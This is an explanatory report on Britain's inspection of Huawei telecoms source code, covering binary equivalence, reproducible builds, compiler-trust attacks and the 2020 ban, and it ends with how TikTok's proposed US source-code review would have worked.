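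The Board was no more confident in 2020. The NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of how Huawei would spend the $2 billion. Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G products, but the centre had found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the programme. The NCSC also suspected that Huawei was fixing particular problems in British products instead of changing its methods worldwide.

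This verdict came early, when the programme was only in its second year. The NCSC's technical director had thought Huawei would need about five years at best. The Board had no formal authority over the programme, so it could judge the results only from the products that reached Britain. It gave no new verdict on the $2 billion programme in its 2021 report.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

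The Board's overall conclusions became less favourable over time. The UK Government's summary of the 2017 report repeated a favourable finding that a Cabinet Office spokesman had given to The Register (2015) in the Board's first year.

| Report | Year of technical work | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014 | The centre provided assurance that risks were "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2016 | 2015 | The same |
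| 2017 | 2016 | The same |
| 2018 | 2017 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 2018 | Limited assurance, with no material progress on the problems reported in 2018 |
| 2020 | 2019 | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | "No overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's products, but sustained progress on individual problems |

The telecoms website Commsrisk described the 2018 report as the first that did not give Huawei's technology a clean bill of health. The change was less sudden than it looks in the table, because the Board had already explained in 2017 that inspectors could not match the source code they read to the binaries in use, which limited the assurance anyone could give. By 2018 the Board had also learned about the old operating system.

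The Board's confidence fell at least partly because it knew more about Huawei's products, and the software had not necessarily become worse. In 2016 the Board recorded a marked reduction in basic errors over the previous five years, although the code still fell short of good industry practice. The inspectors were also getting better at finding subtle flaws.

The Board used "limited assurance" to mean that Huawei's way of making and maintaining software would make the risks hard to manage in the long term. It did not mean that British networks had become more dangerous, and in 2019 and 2020 it specifically denied this. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had given it a fairly good understanding of the defects in existing equipment. It had no such understanding of products the centre had not examined, and thought it highly likely that they contained new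 problems.

In its 2021 report, the Board found no overall improvement in Huawei's products during 2020, and it acknowledged the effects of the pandemic. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* applied the words "no overall improvement" to the previous three years, not just 2020. The Board did not use the phrase "limited assurance" in the report. It expected a new telecoms security law to improve all suppliers' equipment, and the NCSC hoped to give better assurance about Huawei once the law was in force.

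### Was the inspection working?

In 2019 and 2020, the NCSC told the Board that the centre's discoveries were "an indication of the model working properly". Huawei's equipment would have contained the same defects if nobody had looked for them. Because of the centre, phone companies knew about many of the defects and could protect their networks while waiting for repairs. In an emergency, the NCSC could also use this knowledge to tell Huawei exactly what to fix, as it did once in 2019.

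Critics can reply that years of inspection had not changed how Huawei made software. One of the Board's four objectives for the centre was to help Huawei improve its engineering, and most of the evidence that this was not working comes from the Board's own reports. GCHQ had demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools. In 2016 the centre reported that serious problems remained, but Huawei rejected its findings. Later work confirmed the findings and showed the same problems across the company's product lines. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any national government. Skadden thought the report strengthened American officials' existing case against the company.

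Both sides have a point, because they judge the centre by different standards. It was good at finding flaws and getting Huawei to fix them, but much less successful at changing the company's habits. The NCSC had designed the British system on the assumption that Huawei would follow good industry practice, leaving the inspectors to deal with the remaining risks. When Huawei fell short, about 40 people in Banbury had to look for mistakes that its own engineers should have caught, and look again each time the company released a new version.

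Guo Ping, then Huawei's rotating chairman, replied to the fifth report (Huawei, 2019). He said Huawei was the only technology company willing to open its source code to such demanding inspection, and called for other suppliers' products to be tested too. He pointed out that a fault in another supplier's equipment had disrupted phone networks in Britain and Japan in December 2018. He also cited outside assessments that had rated Huawei's security practices and base stations above those of its competitors.

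The call for equal testing is reasonable. The centre examined only Huawei's products, so a phone company cannot use its findings to judge whether equipment from Ericsson or Nokia would be safer. The outside assessments are less persuasive as a defence of the software in British networks. One measured Huawei's security practices, but the centre had repeatedly found that Huawei's engineers did not follow the company's own rules. A base station with ten publicly known vulnerabilities also would not be safe just because it was better than a competitor's.

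Guo also claimed that the report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, which went further than the Board had. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, not on Chinese state interference, and warned that many different attackers could exploit them. That judgement covered only the flaws the inspectors had found, so it did not rule out a backdoor they had missed. In 2019 they still could not be confident that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks.

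## How could inspectors know that the code they read was the code in use?

Huawei's developers in China built the binaries that ran in British phone networks, so the inspectors in Banbury needed evidence that the developers had used the same source code they sent to Britain. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Britain's spy agency delivers scathing assessment of security risks posed by Huawei* (2019) that GCHQ could not even verify that its 4G masts ran the software Huawei had supplied for review.

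The British strategy had always included confirming that the code inspectors read was the code in use. The centre first tried to match source code to a binary in 2011. By the end of 2018 it had not succeeded for any product in use in a British network.

### Two builds of the same lock

Inspectors could build the source code again and compare the result with the binary in the product. Engineers usually compare hashes, short fingerprints calculated from every byte in a file, instead of whole files.

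Take the electronic lock from the first section, and suppose its program also stores the time of the build. An engineer builds it at 09:14 and again at 09:15, without touching the source code. Here are cut-down versions of the two binaries:

`39 D8 75 05 E8 1B 00 00 00 30 39 31 34`

`39 D8 75 05 E8 1B 00 00 00 30 39 31 35`

The first nine bytes compare the two codes and open the lock. The last four are the characters "0914" in one version and "0915" in the other. Adding up the bytes, which are written in base 16, gives a very simple fingerprint. The totals are 860 and 861, so the fingerprints differ even though the source code is the same and both locks work the same way.

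A saboteur could change the third byte of the 09:15 build from 75 to 74. The value 75 makes the chip skip the opening instruction if the codes differ, while 74 makes it skip the instruction if they match. The lock would then open for every code except the right one. The sabotaged build's bytes would add up to 860, the same total as the untampered build from 09:14.

Adding up bytes is therefore a poor way to make a fingerprint. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, changing one byte produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An inspector using SHA-256 would notice the sabotage, but the hashes of the two honest builds would differ just as much, and the inspector could not tell from the hashes alone which difference mattered.

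A repeatable build removes the harmless difference. The engineer replaces the current time with a fixed value, such as the date of the last change to the source code, and records the exact tools and settings. Anyone who repeats the build should then get the same bytes and the same hash.

Timestamps are only one reason that two builds of the same code can differ. Reproducible Builds (2017), a project that promotes repeatable builds of free software, listed the problems its contributors dealt with in one week that November. Some programs stored the date or the name of the build folder. Others contained random memory addresses or whatever happened to be in the computer's memory during the build.

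The Huawei centre set itself an easier target, which was a binary equivalent to the one Huawei had released but "not necessarily identical". With the lock, an inspector could compare the two honest files, see that only the last byte differed, trace the difference to the clock and accept the match, all within a minute. In a large product with thousands of differences, somebody has to explain each one, and the saboteur's 74 could be among them.

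Inspectors can avoid the comparison by making the official binary themselves, as TikTok later proposed that Oracle should do for its American app.

### The corrupted compiler

Two identical binaries can still contain something that is missing from the source code. The compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary, is itself a binary that somebody had to build. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how an attacker could exploit this.

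Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that always worked. A compiler altered in the same way would make every lock open for 40417, even though that number appeared nowhere in the lock's source code.

An inspector could still find this trick by reading the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second one. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and use the old version to build the new one. Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both tricks whenever it compiled itself. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, because the compiler binary still contains them and adds them to each new version. An inspector could read all the source code for the lock and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

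The idea was about ten years old by then. Thompson had read about it in an Air Force review of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. He suggested in the lecture that "perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software". That is little help to a government that is inspecting the software because it does not trust its developers.

Repeatable builds help inspectors check that the code they read was the code in use. Several organisations can build the same source code on their own computers and compare hashes. If an attacker has tampered with only one of those computers, the hash from that computer will differ from the others. But if the organisations all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary, and the hashes will match.

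Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a way to test the compiler itself. In the simplest case it works like this:

1. Take the suspect compiler's source code and build it with a second compiler from an unrelated maker. The result is a new compiler. Its bytes will differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates differently, but it should behave as the source code dictates.
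2. Use this new compiler to build the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest and was its own builder, the two should be identical. If it contains Thompson's trick, they will differ.

The test fails if the second compiler contains the same trick, but an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated products. The test also requires the compiler's source code, and the compiler must always produce the same output from the same input.

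Thompson's argument limits what the Huawei centre could achieve. Huawei promised in 2016 to supply its build environments, meaning the tools and settings for each build, as well as its source code. If one of those environments had contained a corrupt compiler, Huawei and the centre would both have built the same hidden code into their binaries, and the binaries would have matched. The NCSC's complaint was that Huawei's tools were old and badly managed. Some of them could produce different binaries from the same source code, which would also have interfered with Wheeler's test.

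### The missing source code

The centre's difficulties were much more basic than corrupt compilers. Its attempt in 2011 failed because it did not have all the source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2020 that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been selecting the code for features that British phone companies had bought and sending only that to Banbury.

By leaving out code for features that nobody in Britain had bought, Huawei was choosing what the inspectors read. Those features could still be present in the binary, along with their flaws. Huawei may have had an innocent reason, since it guarded its code closely and may have thought this code was irrelevant.

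For several years the HCSEC Oversight Board's public reports gave little sign of trouble. According to the Board, the centre had written tools to help it establish binary equivalence by the end of 2014. In 2016 the Board called binary equivalence a key capability and said that the early work "shows promise". It also mentioned a "massive oversubscription of code", meaning that Huawei was sending a great deal of code that did not contribute to the finished product. The centre had built a tool to pick out the code that did.

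In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide full source code and binary equivalence for all its products. It agreed to resend the code for every product by December 2017, and finished three months early. The inspectors found that every new package contained more code than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The Board did not publish how much had been missing, or whether the extra code contained serious flaws. In 2020 it wrote that Huawei "appears" to have provided the full code since 2017.

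The centre had therefore spent most of its first seven years working from incomplete source code. The Board's three favourable reports date from that period, although the third, which the UK Government published in July 2017, already described the incomplete deliveries. The Board could also draw on the inspectors' tests of the equipment, but the early source code reviews deserve less weight than they seemed to at the time.

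### One repeatable product

Once it had the full code, the centre could try to build Huawei's products properly. The Board had decided that Huawei's developers should do most of the manual work and the inspectors should check it. The developers soon found that Huawei's own build process was not repeatable. The NCSC and the centre then asked the developers to examine four products from different parts of the company, and they found the same problem in all four.

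The pilot project covered a "broadband head end" (the equipment at the phone company's end of its customers' broadband lines), the 4G base station, equipment for the core of a 4G network, and equipment that carries traffic over optical fibre. The work was so uncertain that the centre did not know what skills it needed, and in 2017 it left three extra posts unfilled that Huawei had agreed to fund.

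By July 2018 one product, the broadband head end, could be repeatably built from source code into the version Huawei had released. The Board expected phone companies to install it. The Board also hoped to have the other three products ready in the first half of 2018 and all of Huawei's British products ready by mid-2020.

No phone company could install the new version, because it depended on things that British networks did not have. Huawei delivered binaries for the other three products during 2018, but the centre did not finish checking any of them that year. It was only starting on the 4G core equipment in December, and it had postponed the optical equipment to 2019.

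The HCSEC Oversight Board asked the centre to find out what was going wrong and published the answer in 2019. Huawei built its products on virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers, without cleaning them first. Many still held source code and other files from earlier builds. If a build accidentally picks up one of these files, repeating it on a clean machine will produce a different binary.

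Some of the tools optimised a program differently depending on settings on the computer that ran them. Huawei's records of its source code were unreliable too. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly in content, and a new release of a product sometimes contained an older version of a component than the previous release. There were also circular dependencies, in which one component relies on another that relies, directly or indirectly, on the first.

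The centre had described many of these defects in the 2016 report that Huawei rejected. Huawei could have started repairs much sooner if it had accepted the findings.

By early 2019 the NCSC was unsure whether binary equivalence was still worth pursuing. The NCSC and the centre agreed that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch. The Board argued that a modern process would normally link source code to binary as a side effect.

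That may have been a demanding standard for the time. In the same week of November 2017, contributors to Reproducible Builds added 73 reviews of packages that did not build repeatably, all from free software projects with nothing to hide. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, John Gilmore (2020) described the centre's security findings in general as "typical industry-wide" issues. But Huawei's problem went well beyond stray dates in its binaries, as the NCSC had only limited confidence that the company understood what was in any given build.

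### Eight builds, or sixteen?

The results improved during 2019, when Huawei simplified its build process for particular British products and the centre verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. For these builds, the HCSEC Oversight Board could say with confidence that the centre had inspected the products in use. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for the official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

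The NCSC doubted that this would last. Huawei was still producing the evidence through a special project for Britain, but the NCSC wanted it to come automatically from the way the company built all its software. Engineers who fix up one release by hand have to repeat the work for the next.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that "during 2020" Huawei had provided products that met the NCSC's expectations for eight product builds, the same number as in its previous report. Taken literally, this would mean eight new builds and sixteen in total. But the Board may have been repeating the earlier figure, since it also repeated Huawei's promise about December 2020 almost word for word. It did not name the builds in either report.

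In 2020 the Board stated that the centre had verified the builds, but in 2021 it wrote only that Huawei had provided them. We can safely conclude that the centre had verified at least eight builds by the end of 2020. That is a modest number for a centre that completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 alone, although the figures are not directly comparable because Huawei could release several builds of one product.

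The Board did not report whether Huawei kept its promise, which had only just taken effect when the period covered by the 2021 report ended.

### Five versions of one base station

A match covers only one build. The NCSC wanted Huawei to supply the same version of each product to every British phone company, so that the centre could do the work once for each product: review the source code, rebuild it and compare the result. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of the 5G base station, which made this impossible.

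Huawei said these versions came from a single product line. Software companies often keep one main version of a product and add small patches for particular customers, so inspectors can review the main version once and then only the patches. But the HCSEC Oversight Board described Huawei's patches as "extremely large", and when a patch rewrites much of a product, inspectors cannot assume that their earlier work still applies.

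Version numbers did not help the inspectors much either. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2016 that a small change in the number did not always mean a small change in the code. The centre could spend weeks on one version and then find that a phone company had installed another with a similar number but a lot of unfamiliar code.

The variety also made repairs less certain. If the centre found a flaw in one phone company's version and Huawei fixed it, a well-run build process would carry the fix to the other four versions. The NCSC could not count on this with Huawei, so somebody had to check. Phone companies also doubted whether software with similar version numbers was consistent. Huawei tested some builds with the settings that a particular customer planned to use, which made them more reliable under those settings but could hide faults that would appear if the customer changed them.

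### What a match proves

If the centre can build a binary from the source code it holds, and can explain every difference from the binary in a phone company's equipment, it has good evidence that Huawei built the product from the code the inspectors reviewed. Anyone at Huawei who wanted to add a backdoor to that binary would then have to put it in source code the inspectors could read, or hide it in the build tools as Thompson had described.

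Inspectors have to compare the code they read with the binary that is actually installed, because a phone company might be running an older release or might install an update the day after the comparison. The NCSC therefore wanted the centre to make the comparison routinely, for every version in use that it had assessed. Testers of AI models have a similar problem if a company can change a model after they have examined it.

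A failed match proves much less. The differences might come from tampering or from an old file on a virtual machine, and Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the second explanation was always plausible. That disorder would have helped a saboteur, because inspectors who expect thousands of unexplained differences have little reason to suspect one more.

A successful match also does not mean that the product is safe. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned in 2019 that linking source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The 4G base station's source code contained a function with "safe" in its name, but the build tools replaced it with an unsafe one. A perfectly repeatable build process would have put the unsafe function in every binary.

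## Why did Britain turn from inspecting Huawei's equipment to removing it?

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in the country's 5G and full-fibre networks under restrictions. On 14 July it banned new purchases of Huawei equipment for 5G networks and ordered the company's existing equipment removed from them by the end of 2027. The government said new American sanctions had made Huawei's future equipment too hard to check. It did not attribute the change to anything the inspectors in Banbury had found.

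### The January decision

Ministers already knew in January that Huawei's engineering was poor, because the Oversight Board had offered only "limited assurance" in its last two reports. They still let the company stay under restrictions that the NCSC had advised, and gave phone companies until 2023 to meet the 35% cap. The restrictions relied on the centre's continued work. According to the UK government, the NCSC's experts thought they could manage the risk on these terms, but warned that further sanctions might change their assessment.

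Some sanctions had been in force since May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. According to the NCSC, this did limited damage because the restrictions mostly applied to products with more than 25% American content, and because Huawei said it had stockpiled the parts it expected to lose. That gave the company time to replace many American components with chips from HiSilicon, its own design subsidiary. By December 2019 the centre had begun to examine the altered products, and the NCSC's first impression was that the inspectors could cope with them.

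### The American rule of May 2020

On 15 May 2020 the American government extended its sanctions to chips that Huawei designed itself. Suppose HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, used American software to design a base station processor, and a factory outside the United States made it with American machines. The processor might contain no American parts, so Huawei could probably have bought it under the 2019 restrictions. Under the new rule, the factory needed an American licence to deliver it to Huawei, whatever parts it contained.

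The rule covered Huawei's existing designs as well as new ones. American technology is so common in chip-making that the NCSC doubted whether any supplier could legally provide Huawei with processors it had designed. The NCSC expected Huawei to face shortages within three to twelve months, depending mainly on how many chips the company had stockpiled, which the NCSC did not know.

Another part of the rule affected the centre directly. It appeared to restrict Huawei companies from sending one another anything Huawei had produced with controlled American technology. The centre was part of Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei's headquarters might have broken American law by sending designs or binaries to Banbury. The NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing Huawei would not be viable while this problem lasted.

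### Why more inspectors might not have helped

The NCSC hoped to solve the transfer problem by moving the centre into a separate company. It was more worried about what Huawei would send there. Its analysts considered four ways in which Huawei might keep supplying Britain:

- Huawei could defy the sanctions. The company said it would not, and the NCSC feared that the United States might respond by stopping it from supporting equipment already in British networks.
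- The American government could relax the sanctions, which the NCSC thought unlikely.
- Huawei could buy general-purpose processors from other companies.
- Huawei could make its own processors with little or no American technology.

If Huawei had bought general-purpose processors, it would have had to redesign its products around them. Engineers normally choose a processor first and design the rest of the product to suit it, so fitting a different one later can introduce faults. Given Huawei's record, the NCSC did not trust it to make the change safely. The NCSC also thought the United States could easily extend the rule to cover these processors.

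Making processors without American technology would have been much harder. Huawei or its partners would have needed new design software and factory equipment before they could make the chips, and then new products to put the chips in. The NCSC called this "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. If Huawei had rushed the work, the flaws that the centre kept finding would probably have become more common and harder to fix.

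The inspectors would also have had to examine the new tools, because a corrupt tool could add hidden code to a binary, as Thompson's compiler did. Checking a whole set of unfamiliar tools would have taken much of the time of the centre's roughly 40 staff. The NCSC did not think the centre could keep evaluating new equipment at the same rate, or recruit enough specialists to make up the difference. Even with enough staff, the inspectors might never have gained confidence in the new tools, because the NCSC knew of no mature ones.

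All of this was a forecast, because Huawei had not yet made the redesigned equipment and the centre could not inspect it. Huawei was still working out what the rule meant, and the NCSC admitted that its own understanding might change. But phone companies were making long-term plans and might have committed to products that the NCSC could not approve. Waiting for better evidence would have made the decision more expensive to reverse.

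### What the NCSC advised and what ministers ordered

The NCSC's advice was narrower than the government's decision. In the table, "redesigned" means Huawei had changed the equipment to comply with the May 2020 rule.

| Huawei equipment | NCSC's revised strategy | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5G equipment already in use | Still covered | Remove by the end of 2027 |
| New 5G equipment of the old design | Still covered | No purchases after 31 December 2020, and removal by the end of 2027 |
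| Redesigned 5G equipment | Not covered, so phone companies could not use it | Stop buying it |
| Redesigned equipment for carrying data between sites | Not covered | Stop buying it |
| Full-fibre access equipment | Covered for a short transition, subject to consultation | Stop buying it after a transition of no more than about two years |

Fibre was an exception because Nokia was the only established alternative. Openreach, the part of BT that runs most of Britain's fixed-line network, had chosen a third supplier, ADTRAN, but ADTRAN needed time to expand. The NCSC wrote that it would have recommended excluding Huawei's new equipment from fixed and mobile access networks "in almost any other circumstance". It planned to focus the centre's work on redesigned fibre equipment, but warned that even this might not provide enough assurance.

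The NCSC also considered removing Huawei from every fixed and mobile network, but concluded that replacing so much equipment quickly would be "perilous". The government's seven-year deadline for 5G avoided some of this danger. BT and Vodafone had both warned that they needed at least five years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

### Security or politics?

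Huawei blamed politics for the ban. Its British spokesman, Ed Brewster, also said that the ban would push up bills and that it threatened to put Britain in the "digital slow lane" (Telecoms Tech News, 2020). Oliver Dowden acknowledged that the purchase ban alone would delay 5G by a year (BBC, *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027*).

The Chinese government's response was harsher. Its representative accused Britain of "politicizing commercial and technological issues at all costs" and warned that Chinese investment in the country faced greater threats (WorldECR, 2020). Some Western journalists also saw political pressure behind the decision. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that Britain had "finally given in" to the United States and to many Conservative MPs. DW's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks* (2020) noted that tensions between Britain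 and China were growing.

These explanations overlap with the NCSC's, because American policy had created the technical problem. The NCSC's argument included a political forecast that the American government would keep tightening the sanctions until they worked, which made any solution for Huawei look temporary.

Ministers had accepted the risk of poor engineering in January, so it cannot explain the timing of the decision to remove Huawei's equipment. The new sanctions can explain both the timing and why Britain would stop buying redesigned equipment, for which they were a convincing reason. The exception for fibre also supports the NCSC's account. If the government had only wanted to please the United States, it would have had little reason to let Huawei keep supplying fibre networks, although cost may also have influenced that exception.

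The order to remove existing 5G equipment is harder to explain on technical grounds. The NCSC was willing to keep overseeing that equipment, along with new equipment of the old design. Huawei had offered to set aside enough of its stockpile to meet two British phone companies' expected needs for five years. The purchase ban stopped the companies from buying this stock for 5G, even though the centre could probably have kept inspecting the equipment as before.

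Ministers may have worried that Huawei's equipment would become impossible to maintain. The NCSC warned that future sanctions could stop Huawei from supporting it, and recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain it. A network becomes less safe if nobody can fix its flaws, which was a reason to set a date for removing the equipment. But Dowden promised to put "an irreversible path" to removal into law by the next election, while the NCSC intended to keep reviewing its advice as circumstances changed. Because the American government could lift sanctions, they are hard to use as a justification for making removal irreversible. Dowden's promise makes more sense as a way to satisfy MPs who wanted Huawei gone.

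The sanctions probably gave Britain a real security reason to stop buying new Huawei equipment, and politics probably made the ban wider and more permanent than security required.

### A new owner for the centre

The centre stayed open after the July decision. Phone companies would be using Huawei's equipment for years, and the government still required an NCSC mitigation strategy for it. On 1 November 2020, with the NCSC's agreement, Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List and existed only to hold the centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board described the transfer as "the only option" for keeping the centre running.

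The transfer changed the centre's position under American law, but Huawei's Chinese parent company still owned it indirectly, and the controls on Huawei's influence stayed the same. The Board reported that the sanctions had affected the centre's productivity in 2020, but did not separate their effect from the pandemic's.

The Board expected phone companies to submit far fewer new products for evaluation, but it still called the centre "an essential component" of Britain's strategy. In 2020, the inspectors tested a new type of report to help Huawei and the phone companies meet requirements that the NCSC expected to introduce.

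### Enforcing the removal

The government needed a new law to enforce its July 2020 decision, and Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021. The Act placed new security duties on phone companies and let ministers restrict the companies' use of any supplier that the government had publicly designated as a security risk. In October 2022 ministers designated Huawei and issued a direction to 35 network operators, which made the 2027 deadline legally binding.

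That deadline is now about a year away, but it applies only to 5G. After it passes, fixed broadband networks may still contain Huawei equipment that phone companies bought before the restrictions, and someone will need to look for flaws in its software as long as it is in use.

It is unclear whether the centre in Banbury is still doing this, or whether the Oversight Board still operates. The Board's latest public report dates from June 2021 and covers work up to the end of 2020. The Board had extended Ernst & Young's audit contract to cover 2022, so it evidently expected to continue. Without a later report, the public cannot tell what the inspectors have found since or whether Huawei's remaining equipment is getting safer.

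### Secret orders and wider testing

The government now wants similar powers over suppliers in other industries. In August 2026 Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would grant them. The House of Commons had passed the Bill on 16 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

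Under the proposals, ministers could order a company to stop buying from a supplier, restrict its use of the supplier's products, or make it modify or remove equipment it already has. The powers would cover sectors including data centres, energy, water, transport and health. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) compares the proposals with the 2021 Act.

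| | 2021 Act | August 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly naming the supplier as a risk | Required before ministers act | Not required |
| Giving the supplier a copy of the order | Required | Not required |
| Consulting the supplier and the company using its products | Normally required | Ministers could skip it on national security grounds |
| Announcing that an order exists | Not required | Required, but the notice need not name the supplier |

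The public might learn, for instance, that a water company had received an order, but not which supplier it had to stop using. Ministers could also forbid the company to discuss the order. They would have to tell Parliament each year how many orders they had issued and which sectors these affected. Lloyd said the powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises".

A minister would not need an inspector's report to use these powers. Under the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, published in September, the minister would only have to consider that a supplier's product could create a national security risk and that the order was necessary and proportionate. The minister could also set up a scheme requiring companies to submit certain purchases for review. This would be faster than setting up another centre like the one in Banbury, and ministers could use it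 against a supplier that refused to show anyone its code.

Secrecy would make the decisions much harder to check. Anyone can compare the NCSC's published analysis of Huawei with the ministers' order and see where the order went further. If an order were secret, outsiders might not know which supplier to ask about. There is an argument for withholding some details, since a public warning could reveal an unrepaired flaw or an intelligence source, but it does not justify hiding the supplier's name in every case.

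The Bill was still before Parliament in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Parliament may have altered the supplier powers since the government proposed them.

Britain also has a testing body that is not tied to one supplier, the UK Telecoms Lab. Its managing director, Joanna Cavan, told Le Maistre (2026) in *The UK Telecoms Lab's role in national security* that it looks for vulnerabilities and runs security tests with all the suppliers and operators in Britain's critical telecoms networks. Guo Ping, Huawei's former rotating chairman, had asked for other companies' products to be tested too, and this kind of work could help phone companies compare them. But Huawei opened its code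 to a centre that it owned, after years of negotiation and under the threat of losing British business. To read every supplier's source code, a laboratory would need similar cooperation from companies that the government has much less reason to distrust.

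## How was the review of TikTok's source code supposed to work?

TikTok offered to open its source code to inspectors while its parent company, ByteDance, was fighting an order to sell the American business. ByteDance had acquired another video app, Musical.ly, in November 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the following year. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) began asking about the deal in 2019. In July 2020 it told ByteDance that it had found no measures that would resolve its concerns, and on 14 August President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up everything it used to run TikTok in the United States.

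ByteDance went to court that November, but the case paused while the company negotiated with CFIUS. TikTok dates the start of Project Texas to March 2021. By 23 August 2022 the talks had produced a draft National Security Agreement, which TikTok later described in a court petition as 90 pages long. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a collection of documents from that case, includes a redacted copy of the draft.

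Nobody signed the draft agreement. According to TikTok's account in the Dayton Daily News, American officials found it insufficient and wanted ByteDance to sell. TikTok still put parts of the plan into practice, but they weren't binding without a signed contract.

### An American company inside TikTok

Under the draft, ByteDance would have to set up a subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS) to handle the work that most worried the government. USDS would look after American users' private data, do any content moderation that required such data, and help Oracle inspect and release the software. ByteDance would own USDS indirectly and pay for it, but could not take part in running it.

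Three directors would govern USDS. They had to be American citizens with no other nationality, and could never have worked for ByteDance or had financial ties to it. TikTok would nominate them, and the government agencies monitoring the agreement for CFIUS could reject any nominee. The directors would have to put American national security, as those agencies defined it, ahead of the interests of USDS. They would also form a Security Committee with sole authority over data security and cyber security. A security officer would report only to this committee, and TikTok could not dismiss the officer if the government objected.

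The draft fixed each director's pay for a whole term, so TikTok could not use a yearly bonus to reward or punish a director. The Huawei centre's auditors had warned of the same risk with the centre's managing director. But the pay could include stock awards from ByteDance or its TikTok companies, which would have given the directors a personal interest in the business they were supposed to restrain. Such awards are hard to reconcile with the ban on financial ties.

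Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company, would host the American version of TikTok. Oracle and USDS would monitor all traffic between Oracle's cloud and ByteDance's systems, and Oracle could block anything unexpected. It would have one day to report any suspicious exchange that might have exposed the American service.

Some data still had to leave the United States so that Americans' videos and messages could reach people abroad. The draft therefore let out public videos and comments, along with certain technical and business data. It protected users' private messages, viewing histories and locations, even after TikTok had removed the users' names.

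TikTok told Perault and Sacks that six outside organisations would watch over the arrangement:

- Oracle would host the service and inspect the code.
- A source-code inspector would examine the code independently of Oracle.
- A data-deletion auditor would confirm that TikTok had erased older American data from its own servers in Virginia and Singapore.
- A cyber security auditor would examine the American service once.
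- A monitor would check that TikTok obeyed the agreement.
- Another auditor would assess compliance each year if CFIUS asked.

### From Beijing to an American phone

Suppose a ByteDance engineer in Beijing rewrites the part of the app that reads a phone's contact list to find the user's friends. A malicious version could still find them while also sending the whole list to an intelligence agency.

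ByteDance had to keep an up-to-date copy of its source code in a Dedicated Transparency Center, a secure site where inspectors could read the code but not take it away. Oracle would therefore see the engineer's change soon after it was made. The main centre had to be in the United States, though Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could host supporting centres. ByteDance could monitor the centres to protect its trade secrets, as long as the monitoring did not compromise Oracle's inspection.

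For each version of the software, ByteDance also had to supply a list of every component and its origin. Oracle would compare this list with the code and with records of known vulnerabilities. A reliable list would have helped the inspectors in Banbury, who found 70 full copies of OpenSSL in one Huawei base station.

Oracle's engineers would then read the new code and check it with automated tools. Oracle alone would decide when the inspection was complete, and TikTok could not release the app update before then. If Oracle believed the code was malicious, it had to tell the government before it told ByteDance, and it could black out parts of the report that ByteDance received. If Oracle found a serious vulnerability that it did not believe was malicious, it would tell both ByteDance and the government within one business day.

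The separate source-code inspector would provide a second opinion. USDS and Oracle would choose the firm, subject to the government's approval, and TikTok would deposit the inspector's fee each year in an account controlled by a third party. The inspector would report directly to the government but would not have to approve each update, so the contact-list change could reach the public before the inspector reviewed it.

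Once Oracle had approved the change, Oracle or USDS would build the app, and ByteDance was not allowed to. This avoided the problem of matching the shipped software to the reviewed source code, which had occupied the Huawei centre for years. A corrupt compiler could still have added hidden code, as Thompson showed, but only if it had first got into the build systems that Oracle and USDS controlled.

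Oracle would send the finished app to the Apple and Google app stores. It would also run the app inside a sandbox, software that checked what the app sent from each phone and could block it. If the inspectors missed code that stole contact lists, the sandbox might still catch the lists being sent.

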